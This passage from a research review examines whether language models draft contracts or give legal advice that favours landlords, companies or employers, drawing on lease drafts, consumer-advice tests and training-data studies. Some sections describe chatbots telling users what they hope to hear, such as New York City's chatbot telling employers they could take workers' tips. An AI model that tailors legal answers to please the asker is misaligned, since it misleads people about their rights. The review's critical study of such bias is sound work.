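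The prompts targeted failures, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer bad clauses than the 27.2% in the study. This matters less when comparing the three settings, since all of them used the same 34 failures.

### Thirteen contracts from one-line prompts

In an older and much smaller exercise with public prompts, *Generative Contracts*, Williams had GPT-4 write 13 contracts in June 2023, including leases, an employment agreement and a bill of sale. Each prompt was a sentence or two that someone without legal knowledge could write, giving the parties, the price and little else. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the drafts are best read as history, but they are among the few published in full with their prompts.

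Williams found that the contracts were readable and enforceable, in that each contained enough to form a binding agreement. Most were only a page or two long and left out topics that a lawyer would cover. There were some odd terms, such as a requirement that a gardener carry workers' compensation insurance. Williams did not measure whether the contracts favoured one party, but the drafts give some idea.

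The prompt for the residential lease asked for a one-year lease of a flat in California at $1,500 a month, and named the landlord and the tenant without favouring either. The draft contains almost the same clause as the Massachusetts tenant's lease, with no exception for negligence: "Landlord is not responsible for any damage to Tenant's personal property." California's Civil Code voids lease terms that waive a residential landlord's duty of care to prevent such damage, so the clause is probably void where the landlord was careless. Williams says this contract is enforceable, which can be true of the contract as a whole even if one clause is not enforceable.

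The rest of the lease consists mostly of the tenant's duties. The tenant pays a deposit, but the lease doesn't mention returning it. The tenant must keep the flat in good condition, and the landlord doesn't promise to repair anything. The landlord can end the lease if the tenant breaks it, but the lease gives the tenant no matching right. In a lease, "quiet enjoyment" normally refers to the landlord's promise not to disturb the tenant, but under the heading "Quiet Enjoyment" GPT-4 wrote a duty for the tenant not to disturb other people.

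Compared with the law's default rules, the lease is less one-sided than it looks. It doesn't mention repairs or the return of the deposit, but California law requires both anyway, so those omissions would score 0 rather than −1 on Marotta-Wurgler's index. The lease also contains only one of the four harsh clauses that Hoffman and Strezhnev looked for in Philadelphia. But tenants may not know what the law adds. Furth-Matzkin's participants were much less likely to plan to contact the landlord when their lease omitted their right than when it stated it.

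An omission can also help the weaker party. Williams cites the commercial lease as an example of missing terms because it doesn't cover subleasing. Commercial leases usually restrict subleasing, but a tenant is generally free to sublease if the lease doesn't mention it, so GPT-4 gave this tenant a better deal than the market would have. The employment agreement has no non-compete clause, though California wouldn't enforce one anyway. It lets either side end the agreement on reasonable notice, but its confidentiality clause binds only the employee.

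Of the contracts the model wrote, the terms of service for an app look most like those that companies write. The company can change the terms by posting new ones, close an account without notice and disclaim all warranties. Favouring the company is reasonable here, since normally only the company would ask for terms of service.

Williams argues that consumers who can't afford a lawyer should compare such drafts with a handshake deal, and that GPT-4's drafts are probably at least as good. This is surely right for recording the rent and the dates. But the tenant would have been better off with a handshake when it came to damaged belongings, because the legal rule would have applied with no clause appearing to contradict it.

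### Protection for the buyer, on request

Williams also worked through a car sale in which two friends, Alice and Bob, use ChatGPT together. The bill of sale it wrote included a clause selling the car "as is" and disclaiming all warranties, which neither of them had mentioned. When they asked what the clause meant, ChatGPT explained it accurately and called it standard in used car sales. It added that a seller who hides a defect may still be liable. Bob, the buyer, didn't like the clause, so they asked for an alternative that would protect him better. ChatGPT offered a 30-day warranty against undisclosed mechanical defects, with repairs capped at $1,000, and pointed out that this was worse for Alice.

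Two facts complicate this apparent example of a default that favours the seller. The conversation opened with "I want to sell my used car to my friend", so the model had reason to think it was helping the seller. The clause also changes less than it seems to, because in American law only merchants give the implied warranty that goods are of ordinary quality, and Alice isn't a merchant. A private buyer usually takes a used car as it is, whether or not the contract includes the clause.

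Bob got a warranty because he read the draft, asked about a term he didn't understand and then asked for something better. ChatGPT gave him all the help he requested, but a buyer who simply signed the first draft would have got none of that help. Default terms therefore matter most to people who don't know they can ask for better ones.

### Drafts for each side

Comparing a model's neutral draft with the drafts it writes for each party would show whether it leans toward one of them. Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson (2025), in *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models*, came close to this with eight models, most of them very small by today's standards. One model wrote a short contract for the sale of 100 machines, with no instruction to favour either side. A second model improved it for the buyer, and the first then improved it for the seller. The other six models judged which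 party the final version favoured.

Sellers won 163 (58%) of the judgements that counted, and buyers won 117. In the description of the method, the seller edits last, which could easily explain the sellers' lead. But in discussing the study's limits, Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson write that the buyer edited last, which would make the lead surprising. The judges also always saw "Seller" as option A and "Buyer" as option B. Grimmelmann and colleagues found that some models tend to pick A whatever it stands for, so the order of the options alone might explain the lead.

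The study's most useful document for this question is the first draft, which a model wrote before anyone told it to take a side, but nobody judged that draft.

A better version of the experiment could use Marotta-Wurgler's index. Suppose a model's lease for a landlord scores −6 against the law's default rules, and its lease for a tenant scores +4. A lease for an unnamed user that scores −1 would be halfway between the two, and one that scores −4 would be 80% of the way from the tenant's version to the landlord's. The model should write each lease many times, since a single draft may be unusual. Lawyers should score the drafts without knowing which prompt produced them.

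Even if a model's leases clearly favoured the landlord, the reason might be that the model assumes the user is a landlord, which is usually correct because landlords normally supply the lease. Researchers could check by adding a sentence to the prompt in which the user says that the two parties have agreed to write a fair lease together. If the draft barely changed, the model would be treating the landlord's terms as neutral, whereas a large change would mean it had assumed the user was a landlord.

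### Compared with what lawyers write

Research that compares models with human drafters has mostly measured quality. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports on a test by LegalBenchmarks.ai, which gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers' first drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, compared with 70% for the best lawyer.

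The lawyers were better than the tools at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side. A model that automatically wrote the usual term harshest on the other side wouldn't make such concessions, so the tools seem to have been too soft at least some of the time. However, the other side in such commercial deals is often a business, so the result may not carry over to leases.

The other finding is that, in tasks with a high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts and general chatbots in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. One such task involved a penalty clause that New York courts might refuse to enforce. The tools could therefore draft a clause and also warn that it might be unenforceable. A landlord who receives such a warning with a draft lease may have the clause removed, but the tenant sees only the lease and not the warning.

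None of these studies compares models' leases with the free forms available online, which is the most realistic comparison for a small landlord, since few would pay a lawyer to write a lease from scratch. In Philadelphia, such forms were harsher on tenants than landlords' own leases. If a model's neutral lease scored −3 and the popular local form scored −6, the model's lease would favour the landlord but still leave tenants better off than they are now.

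## Does a model's advice depend on which party asks?

A landlord and a tenant who each ask a chatbot privately about the same lease may get different answers. In several experiments, models changed their advice based on details about the user, usually by small amounts. There is no good evidence that they consistently favour companies, landlords or employers. Testers have recorded some errors that favour the company and others that favour the consumer, and some that seem to favour the consumer would cost the consumer money.

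### Agreeing with the user or siding with a party

Suppose a Massachusetts landlord asks a chatbot whether a lease clause freeing him from liability for negligence is valid, and it wrongly says yes. The chatbot may be telling him what he hopes to hear, or it may side with landlords whoever asks. Having the tenant ask about the same clause can show which, because a chatbot that sides with landlords will still call it valid, while one that agrees with users will call it void.

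A model can favour landlords and also favour whichever party asks. Suppose the law favours the landlord in half of a set of disputes, and the model sides with the landlord in 80% of them when the landlord asks and 50% when the tenant asks. The average is 65%, so the model leans toward landlords by 15 points. It also shifts its answers 15 points from that average toward whichever party asks. The two biases cancel out when the tenant asks, so a test that used only tenants' questions would find that the right share of answers favoured landlords and would miss both biases.

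Recent models don't always change their position to match a user's stated preference. In one example from *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Grok 4.6 rejected large-scale cancellation of student debt in almost the same words whether the user leaned for or against it. In another, a user leaned toward letting an executive exploit a competitor's confidential information, and Claude Sonnet 5 argued against it. These are single examples about politics and ethics, so they are weak evidence about contracts.

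### One lease, four kinds of client

Only one published experiment has varied the client while keeping the contract the same. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Carly Snell gave GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, 30 provisions of a commercial lease, one at a time. In each prompt, Snell asked the model to help a client lease space for a business and said only that the client was an individual, a small private corporation, a large public corporation or a nonprofit organisation. The model had to answer with a number from 0 (the client should accept the wording) to 100 (the client should renegotiate it).

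Snell averaged the model's five most likely answers, weighting each by the probability that OpenAI's software reported for it. The calculation for the "Premises" clause and an individual client was as follows.

| Answer | Probability | Answer × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7863 | 19.657 |
| 50 | 0.1118 | 5.591 |
| 75 | 0.0697 | 5.225 |
| 20 | 0.0063 | 0.125 |
| 85 | 0.0058 | 0.497 |
| Total | 0.9799 | 31.095 |

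The five answers cover about 98% of the probability, so Snell divided 31.095 by 0.9799 to get a score of 31.73. This score can shift even when the most likely answer stays at 25. But it is hard to interpret as advice, because the clause only identifies the space and leaves blanks for its size and address, so there is hardly anything to renegotiate. Comparing scores for different clients makes more sense than interpreting one alone.

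For each clause, Snell subtracted the individual's score from each of the other clients' scores. A positive difference means that the model recommended renegotiation more strongly to the organisation than to the individual.

| Client | Average difference | Highest difference | Lowest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small corporation | 3.98 | 39.28 | −5.82 |
| Large corporation | 2.99 | 22.68 | −8.42 |
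| Nonprofit | 3.71 | 29.43 | −5.36 |

The averages are small on a 100-point scale, and most of the differences were close to zero. A few clauses account for a good part of each average. Without each party's highest difference, the average would fall to 2.8 points for the small corporation and the nonprofit, and to 2.3 for the large corporation. All three would still be positive, so one odd clause can't explain the whole pattern. A gap of 39 points on a single clause could matter a great deal to a client who needed that clause changed.

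Snell reports no significance test, because the model's output varies between runs. This variation is a good reason to run the code many times, and she could also have tested the differences across the 30 clauses. The experiment used one prompt and one lease, and Claude helped write the clauses, so they may differ from those in real leases. Snell expects that the exact wording of the prompt affected the results.

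In every prompt the client was the tenant, and Snell never described the landlord. The experiment therefore suggests that the model gave individuals less encouragement to bargain, which is different from supporting landlords. She also deliberately chose fairly neutral clauses, so we can't tell whether the model would have warned an individual about a harsh term. In her lease, the landlord promises to cover claims arising from the landlord's own negligence, the reverse of the clause in the Massachusetts tenant's lease.

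Weaker encouragement might even be sound advice for individuals, because they have less bargaining power than a big company. There is little point in spending a week on a request that the landlord will refuse. Snell suggests that the model may have treated individuals as having less power, but her results fit that explanation poorly. Large corporations should have the most power, yet they got the least extra encouragement on average. Nonprofits, which she expects the model to treat as short of money and influence, got almost as much as small corporations. Perhaps the model treated any organisation as a client with more complicated needs, or the differences between the three are noise.

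### Consumer advice that is wrong in both directions

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights in September 2025. Experts reviewed 228 answers. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%.

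These scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so they don't show which party the errors favoured. The published examples are more helpful.

| Subject | Tools | What they told the user | Whom the error favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a disrupted flight | All | The airline pays only if it was at fault | The airline |
| Refund for a disrupted flight | Copilot | You can always get a full refund | The passenger |
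| Slow broadband | Google's AI Overviews, Meta AI | You can leave any contract without a penalty | The customer |
| Bad building work | Gemini | Withhold money from the builder | The customer, at some risk |
| Travel to Europe's Schengen area | ChatGPT | Travel insurance is mandatory | Insurers |

The flight compensation answers are the best evidence here of a lean toward business, because every tool made the same mistake. An airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and it may still owe money if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Which?'s experts found the answers "overly airline-friendly". A passenger who believed them might never claim. The user was asking as a passenger, so a tendency to agree with the user can't explain the error.

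The broadband answers erred the other way, by overstating customers' rights. Customers can leave a slow service without a penalty only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code, and not all providers have. Which? chose these examples for publication, so counting them wouldn't show which kind of error is more common.

Overstating consumers' rights can harm them. A customer who cancels a broadband contract early on bad advice may be billed for the remaining months, and one who refuses to pay a builder may breach the contract. So a model that overstated consumers' rights as often as it understated them could still leave consumers worse off in both cases.

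In complaints to regulators, by contrast, the errors mostly favour the consumer. Consumer Protection WA's *How reliable is AI when it comes to consumer law?* (2026) describes a Western Australian who dropped a phone off a boat and was told by an AI tool that the seller had to replace it. Another consumer's child threw an iPad on the floor, and AI advised that they were entitled to a repair. A third wanted a refund for a home in a residential park and cited several Supreme Court decisions. Some of those cases didn't exist, and one of the real ones was an appeal over a murder conviction.

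However, a regulator mostly hears from people who think they have a claim. Someone who dropped a valid claim because of a chatbot's advice has no reason to call. Lawsuits are selective in the same way. Mondaq's *Chatbots, Counsel and Caution* discusses a case in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT induced an employee to break a settlement over disability benefits and try to revive the dispute. If the allegation is true, the chatbot may well have agreed too readily with its user. But an insurer is unlikely to sue over advice that persuaded a customer to drop a claim.

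### Tenants and employees

A test of chatbots' advice to tenants found errors that helped landlords more than tenants. The Tenants' Union of NSW, in Australia, posed as a tenant and told ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that the landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text. The tenant asked, "When do I have to move?" In New South Wales, a landlord can end a tenancy for this reason, but the notice must come with specific information and evidence.

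All three tools made mistakes about those requirements. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't mention that the landlord must provide a tenant information statement, and ChatGPT also left out the owner's statement of evidence. Gemini came closest, but it overstated the requirement by suggesting that the evidence had to be a statutory declaration. Gemini's mistake favours the tenant, while the omissions favour the landlord, since a tenant who doesn't know about the documents might move out on a defective notice.

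The question was worded as if the tenant had to move. A model that accepts the user's assumptions would give a date without addressing whether the notice was valid. Accepting those assumptions can therefore work against the user's interests. This is probably common in legal advice, because people who don't know their rights tend to word their questions as if the other side were right. For example, a tenant might ask how to pay for a repair without asking whether the landlord should pay for it.

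Models can also give employees wrong advice by confusing two countries' laws. The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026) reports a warning from the Chamber of Labour in Lower Austria, which advises workers. The Chamber found that AI tools often mix up German and Austrian employment law, which differ on dismissal rules and deadlines for claims. The confusion seems to come from the shared language, so it isn't obviously a bias toward employers.

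Even so, a wrong deadline will usually hurt the employee. A date that is too late may cause the employee to lose the claim, and one that is too early may make the employee think it has already expired. Either error benefits the employer, because the employee has to act. In the first half of 2026 the chamber recovered €70.7 million in around 4,000 cases, or roughly €17,700 a case, so a missed deadline can be expensive. Random errors about procedure can therefore benefit Galanter's repeat players, provided the other side normally makes the claim.

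### New York City's business chatbot

The best-known example of a chatbot favouring employers and landlords is New York City's, which was launched in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules and has since been discontinued. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes 2024 tests in which the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, which are federal help with rent, and that shops could refuse cash, despite a 2020 city law against doing so. SHRM, a human resources association, adds that the chatbot suggested it was legal to fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks.

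Futurism's *Fight City Hall* describes the chatbot's mistake about tips. The chatbot correctly explained that workers must report their tips to the employer, who must report them in turn. It then concluded that the employer could keep some of the money, which doesn't follow from the reporting rule but suited the person asking.

All of these errors favoured the business. But the chatbot was intended for business owners, so it may have been agreeing with its users, favouring employers and landlords, or both. Asking it a waiter's question, "Can my boss take a cut of my tips?", would have helped to separate the two, because agreement with the user couldn't explain a "yes". The chatbot may also simply have tended to answer "yes", although the models in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* leaned toward "no" on English questions. The reporters were looking for failures, so their examples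 don't show how often the chatbot was wrong.

The city at first kept the chatbot online despite the criticism (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot*). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and promised to fix them, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Officials told users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice, improved some answers and apparently restricted the questions it would answer.

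In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said ending it was one way to save money as the city faced a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup, building its foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down.

### Cues about who the user is

A user may reveal more about themselves than which side of a contract they are on. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether this other information affects models' answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, added the same new question to the end of each, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer it. Any consistent difference in the answers between groups of users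 therefore had to come from the earlier conversation.

The most relevant questions are the legal ones, such as "Can I refuse to let my employer track my location through my phone?" Kearney and colleagues recorded whether each answer helped the user or the user's opponent, and balanced the questions so that a tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't distort the results. Qwen3 gave helpful answers more often to Black users than to White users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity. Llama 3 gave them more often to women and non-binary people than to men.

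The two models' biases in legal answers tended to go in opposite directions across groups (correlation −0.52), so the models did not share a bias for or against particular users. The researchers chose the legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the effects would probably be smaller for ordinary questions. When users asked what starting salary to expect, both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. The largest average difference of any kind was just over $400.

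This method could also show whether models give employees overly pessimistic advice, if researchers compared how often the answers favour the employee with how often the law does. But Kearney and colleagues compared users only with each other and didn't check whether the answers were correct, so their measure would have recorded no bias if a model had wrongly favoured the employer in every conversation.

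Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, changed the parties' names in a Czech divorce case. In one version, one parent has repeatedly injured the other, and the model proposes how to divide the children's time. GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the time when the parent was named Adam and 22% when named Eve. The parents' circumstances differed slightly, so the researchers also replaced the names with "Parent1" and "Parent2". The violent parent then received 15% in Adam's circumstances and 5% in Eve's, so the names had reversed which of the two received more time. The results are preliminary, and the model's answers varied widely between runs. For most of the other harmful behaviours in the study, the gap between Adam and Eve was only a few points.

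A cue about power is closer to the difference between a repeat player and a one-shot player. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. The user was a newcomer, an established figure or a dominant one. If models sided with the powerful, they should have refused dominant users less often.

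The user's standing had no detectable effect on refusals within any single type of request. Across all types combined, the odds of a refusal rose by 36% with each step up in standing. A model that refused newcomers 10% of the time would then refuse established users about 13% of the time and dominant users about 17%. This is weak evidence against a general lean toward the powerful, because the p-value was 0.032 and users of different standing made different requests, which may have varied in other ways. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the advice a model gives. A model could turn down a large landlord's request for more power over tenants and still tell a tenant that a void clause is binding.

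### A lean that needs no cue

Models can also favour one kind of option when they know nothing about the user. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. That may partly be good advice, and the prompts asked for the best options at the moment, which seems to encourage models to recommend AI. The models favoured AI as a field, and the study didn't test whether they promote their own developers' products.

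The salary results are more convincing because Trabelsi and colleagues could compare them with official records. They matched AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs, then changed only the job title in the prompt. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. In a separate comparison of predictions with recorded salaries, all 11 models overestimated pay by more for the AI jobs than for the others.

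Agreement with the user can't explain this result, because the prompts contained no user to agree with. The models also can't have just been reporting that AI jobs pay more, since they exaggerated the difference. Researchers could use the same approach for tenancy disputes by asking models how much a tenant will recover for a ruined television or a withheld deposit, without saying who is asking, and comparing the estimates with what tribunals awarded. If the models consistently guessed too low, that would be evidence of bias toward landlords.

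## Are the contracts in the training data the cause?

Standard contracts make up only a small share of the general web text that researchers have measured. It is uncertain whether they cause models to favour companies, because Kolt, Snell, and Arbel and Hoffman tested models without changing their training data. In research on political opinions, however, one experiment shows that training a model on slanted documents can shift its answers.

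### How much of the training text is contracts?

Terms of service are easy to collect because commercial websites usually link to them from the home page, as *Structural Text Segmentation of Legal Documents* (2020) explains. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes legal pages. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) describes how researchers used Common Crawl's list of web addresses to build a collection of privacy policies.

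Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how common such pages are. They sorted a cleaned Common Crawl collection of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 types of page. Legal notices, which include terms of service, privacy policies, disclaimers and licences, made up 0.6% of the tokens, or about 1.2 billion. The figure is approximate because a small model did the sorting, and it disagreed with the larger model it was imitating on about 8% of pages, even among those the larger model had classified with high confidence.

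Developers often keep only the pages that score well on a quality filter. Wettig and colleagues examined two such filters. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, while DCLM favours pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

| Type of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
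| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Collections of legal documents contain far more contracts, but few of the kind that consumers sign. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is a 256 GB collection of mostly American legal text. About 56 GB of it is contracts, largely business agreements that companies had to file with the US securities regulator. It includes only 50 terms of service and about 2,600 credit card agreements, which together take up less than 0.1 GB.

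*CUAD* (2021) introduced a labelled set of contracts from the same regulator's database. It describes these contracts as more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general, so they may not consistently favour one side.

Newer collections have the same limitation. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes one with an estimated 1.35 trillion tokens, about 72% of them from securities filings. These are filings of every kind, and the published totals don't count contracts separately. Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023), in *MultiLegalPile*, gathered 689 GB of legal text in 24 languages, less than 10% of it contracts. They point out that contracts may make up most legal text, but that companies keep most of them private.

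If models have learned from contracts to favour companies over consumers, they probably learned it from the terms of service and templates on the open web. None of these breakdowns lists residential leases separately, so nobody can tell from them how many leases like the Massachusetts tenant's a model has seen.

The leading developers don't publish such breakdowns for their models. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* that many commercial developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclose very little about their training text, not even its size or sources. So the open collections are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT or Claude learned from.

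### Text that takes the other side

Models also learn from text that criticises one-sided terms or explains why they are void. *Pile of Law* has about 79 GB of court opinions, 9 GB of state statutes, and around 147,000 threads from two Reddit forums about legal questions. Henderson and colleagues kept only threads with at least one well-rated answer, and these still contain four times as much text as the consumer contracts in the collection.

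Question-and-answer forums supply slightly more text than legal notices on the open web, and about 20 times as much after the DCLM filter. But most forum pages are about other things, such as programming, so the table gives only an upper limit on how much criticism of contracts they contain. The same goes for government websites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found a lot of US government text in C4, an older web collection, and some of it may well be advice for tenants and consumers.

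Niklaus and colleagues provide another rough measure. They searched a multilingual web collection for legal citations, such as "Art. 5", and found them on about one page in 1,000. This method finds statutes, judgments and tenants' guides that cite the law, but misses terms of service that don't cite it.

Some of this text supports the drafter. A court may enforce a clause, and a landlords' association may recommend it. Even a complaint about a fee is evidence that companies charge it.

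Overall shares can also be misleading, because what a model learns about a clause depends mostly on the pages that mention it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined CulturaX, a collection derived from Common Crawl. Only 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, but the share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the copies were elsewhere on the web. Standard clauses probably spread in a similar way, as small businesses copy one another's terms.

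The equivalent figure for the tenant's clause would be the share of pages mentioning it that are leases rather than tenants' guides or judgments. Researchers could count this in an open collection, and it would be much more informative than the 0.6%.

### How a one-sided mixture creates an expectation

The mix of contracts in the training data matters. Suppose a model learns from 100 contracts between companies and customers, some of which let the company change the terms without the customer's agreement.

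| Who drafted the contract | Contracts | With the term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| The customer's side | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All contracts | 100 | 73 | 73% |

A model that doesn't account for who drafted a contract will predict the term 73% of the time. If it does account for the drafter, it will predict the term only 10% of the time in drafts from the customer's side. When the prompt makes either side equally likely to be the drafter, the best estimate is 45%, halfway between 10% for the customer's drafts and 80% for the other side's.

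Removing half the contracts at random would leave the 73% roughly unchanged, so a low overall share of contracts is only slightly reassuring if the model still sees enough of them to learn the pattern. Removing duplicates could change the result more. Suppose the companies' 90 contracts are copies of 30 distinct forms, 24 of which have the term, while the ten customer-side contracts are all different. Removing the copies would leave 40 contracts, 25 of which (62.5%) have the term.

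The 73% figure correctly describes the collection, but it misleads a customer whose contract came from a different mix of contracts or who asks whether the term is fair. A model can also identify a term as usual without endorsing it. Arbel's simulated respondents predicted that a court would enforce the hidden fee but still called it unfair.

### Other possible causes

A model might favour the company for at least four other reasons, each of which predicts different results. Its answers might agree with whoever is asking, follow the slant of the contract in the prompt, or reflect a tendency learned in post-training. They might also state the law correctly where it favours the company.

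| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Contracts in the training text | The model favours the company whoever asks, even with no contract in the prompt. Models trained on a different mixture differ. |
| Agreement with the user | The model favours the customer when the customer asks. |
| The contract in the prompt | The bias fades without the contract and reverses if someone rewrites the contract to favour the customer. |
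| Post-training | The bias is weak or absent before post-training and appears afterwards. |
| Correct reporting of the law | The answers match lawyers' answers and change when the law does. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The models that Arbel and Hoffman tested relied on both general expectations and the contract's wording, so both the training text and the prompt could plausibly influence answers about fairness. Post-training also uses written examples, and if lawyers for companies wrote many of them, a model could learn the same norms from those examples as from contracts.

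Leases can help test whether a model reports the law or repeats what is common. Notice waivers and exemptions from liability for negligence are both common in Philadelphia, but only the waiver is likely to be lawful. If researchers ask which clauses a court would enforce, a model that reports the law will accept only the waiver, while a model that relies on frequency will accept both. The holdover penalty is both rare and probably unenforceable, so a model could reject it for either reason.

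### Mirrored tests and a skew score

Mirrored tests can show whether a model accepts a burden more readily when it falls on the consumer. Researchers ask the model to rate a clause's acceptability from 0 to 100, then swap the parties and ask again. A simple score summarises the result:

*Skew = rating when the burden is on the consumer − rating when the same burden is on the company − any difference the law justifies*

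Suppose a contract lets a bank suspend a customer's account immediately if it suspects fraud, and the model rates this term 70. In the mirrored version, the customer can immediately suspend payments to the bank on the same suspicion, and the model rates this 45. Lawyers who haven't seen the ratings decide that the law justifies a difference of 10 points, because banks sometimes have a legal duty to freeze suspicious payments. The skew is the remaining 70 − 45 − 10 = 15 points in the bank's favour.

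The result depends on the lawyers' judgement. If they had set the adjustment at 25 points, the skew would have been zero. Several lawyers should therefore set it independently, and researchers should report the resulting range of scores. A mirrored test also needs many clauses, since one odd rating could produce a score of 15.

In consumer contracts the legal adjustment will often be negative, because the law protects consumers more than companies. Massachusetts, for example, bans the clause in the tenant's lease but has no matching ban to protect landlords. Suppose lawyers conclude that the landlord's clause should score 40 points lower than the mirrored one. A model that rates both clauses 50 then has a skew of 50 − 50 − (−40) = 40 in the landlord's favour.

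Researchers can investigate the cause of a skew by comparing scores between conditions, since a skew score alone doesn't identify it. They can distinguish a bias toward companies from agreement with the user by comparing the scores when the company asks with the scores when the customer asks. If the skew falls from 15 to 3 when the prompt describes the clause without the rest of the contract, the surrounding text probably caused most of the skew. Because wording can change a model's verdict, researchers should also ask the model how unacceptable each term is.

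### Before and after post-training

A base model has finished pre-training but has not yet had post-training. Comparing it with the finished version shows roughly when a bias appeared. *How far can bias go?* (2024) made this comparison for gender bias, using the open model OLMo 7B's training data, base model and two later versions.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for politics. They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify whether the documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as more social welfare or tighter limits on migration. They then tested which policies the models supported, using 239 statements from European voting guides with 72 variations of each.

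The models' positions closely matched those in their training documents, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The examples in that stage contained about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with about two in the pre-training text. Post-training therefore seems to have reinforced a pattern that was already there.

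Ceron and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and doesn't show that changing the data would change the models. The four pre-training collections were also so alike in their political positions (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own, and each correlation is based on only eight policies.

General web text does not necessarily make models favor companies. The documents in this study tended to support social welfare and oppose free-market economic policies. If such opinions carry over to questions about contracts, they may offset some of the contracts' influence.

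Base models are hard to question because they often continue the prompt without answering it. Pythia gave so many unusable answers that its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Researchers studying contracts could avoid this problem by giving the base model and the finished model the start of the same lease and measuring how likely each is to add an exception for the landlord's negligence. This test would measure only what text the models predict, so researchers would still need the finished model's ratings of how fair the terms are.

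### Tracing answers to documents

When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for documents that may have influenced an answer. Xu and colleagues did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, using keywords to search five open collections. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in one collection. A language model scored how strongly each document supported the court's decision, and the researchers compared the scores with eight models' answers about the decisions and with surveys of the American public.

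The models' answers strongly reflected the documents but did not correlate strongly with public opinion. This is useful evidence because the questions were about law. However, only two of the eight models were trained on exactly the collection the researchers searched. For the others, the researchers used a similar collection or had none to compare. They also found no significant correlation with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their strongest correlation there. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results don't settle how much post-training matters.

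The same method would work for leases. Researchers could search an open collection for the liability clause, sort the results into leases, guides and judgments, and record whether each document presents the clause as normal or void. If most results for one clause are landlords' leases and most results for another are tenants' guides, a model that reflects its training text should be more likely to describe the first clause as normal. Finding similar documents still wouldn't prove that they caused the model's answer.

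Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training text, but they can test what the model has memorized. Waight and colleagues gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. A similar test with clauses from a popular landlords' form could show whether the form was probably in a model's training text, though a model might complete some clauses correctly just because they use ordinary legal wording.

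### Training matched models on different text

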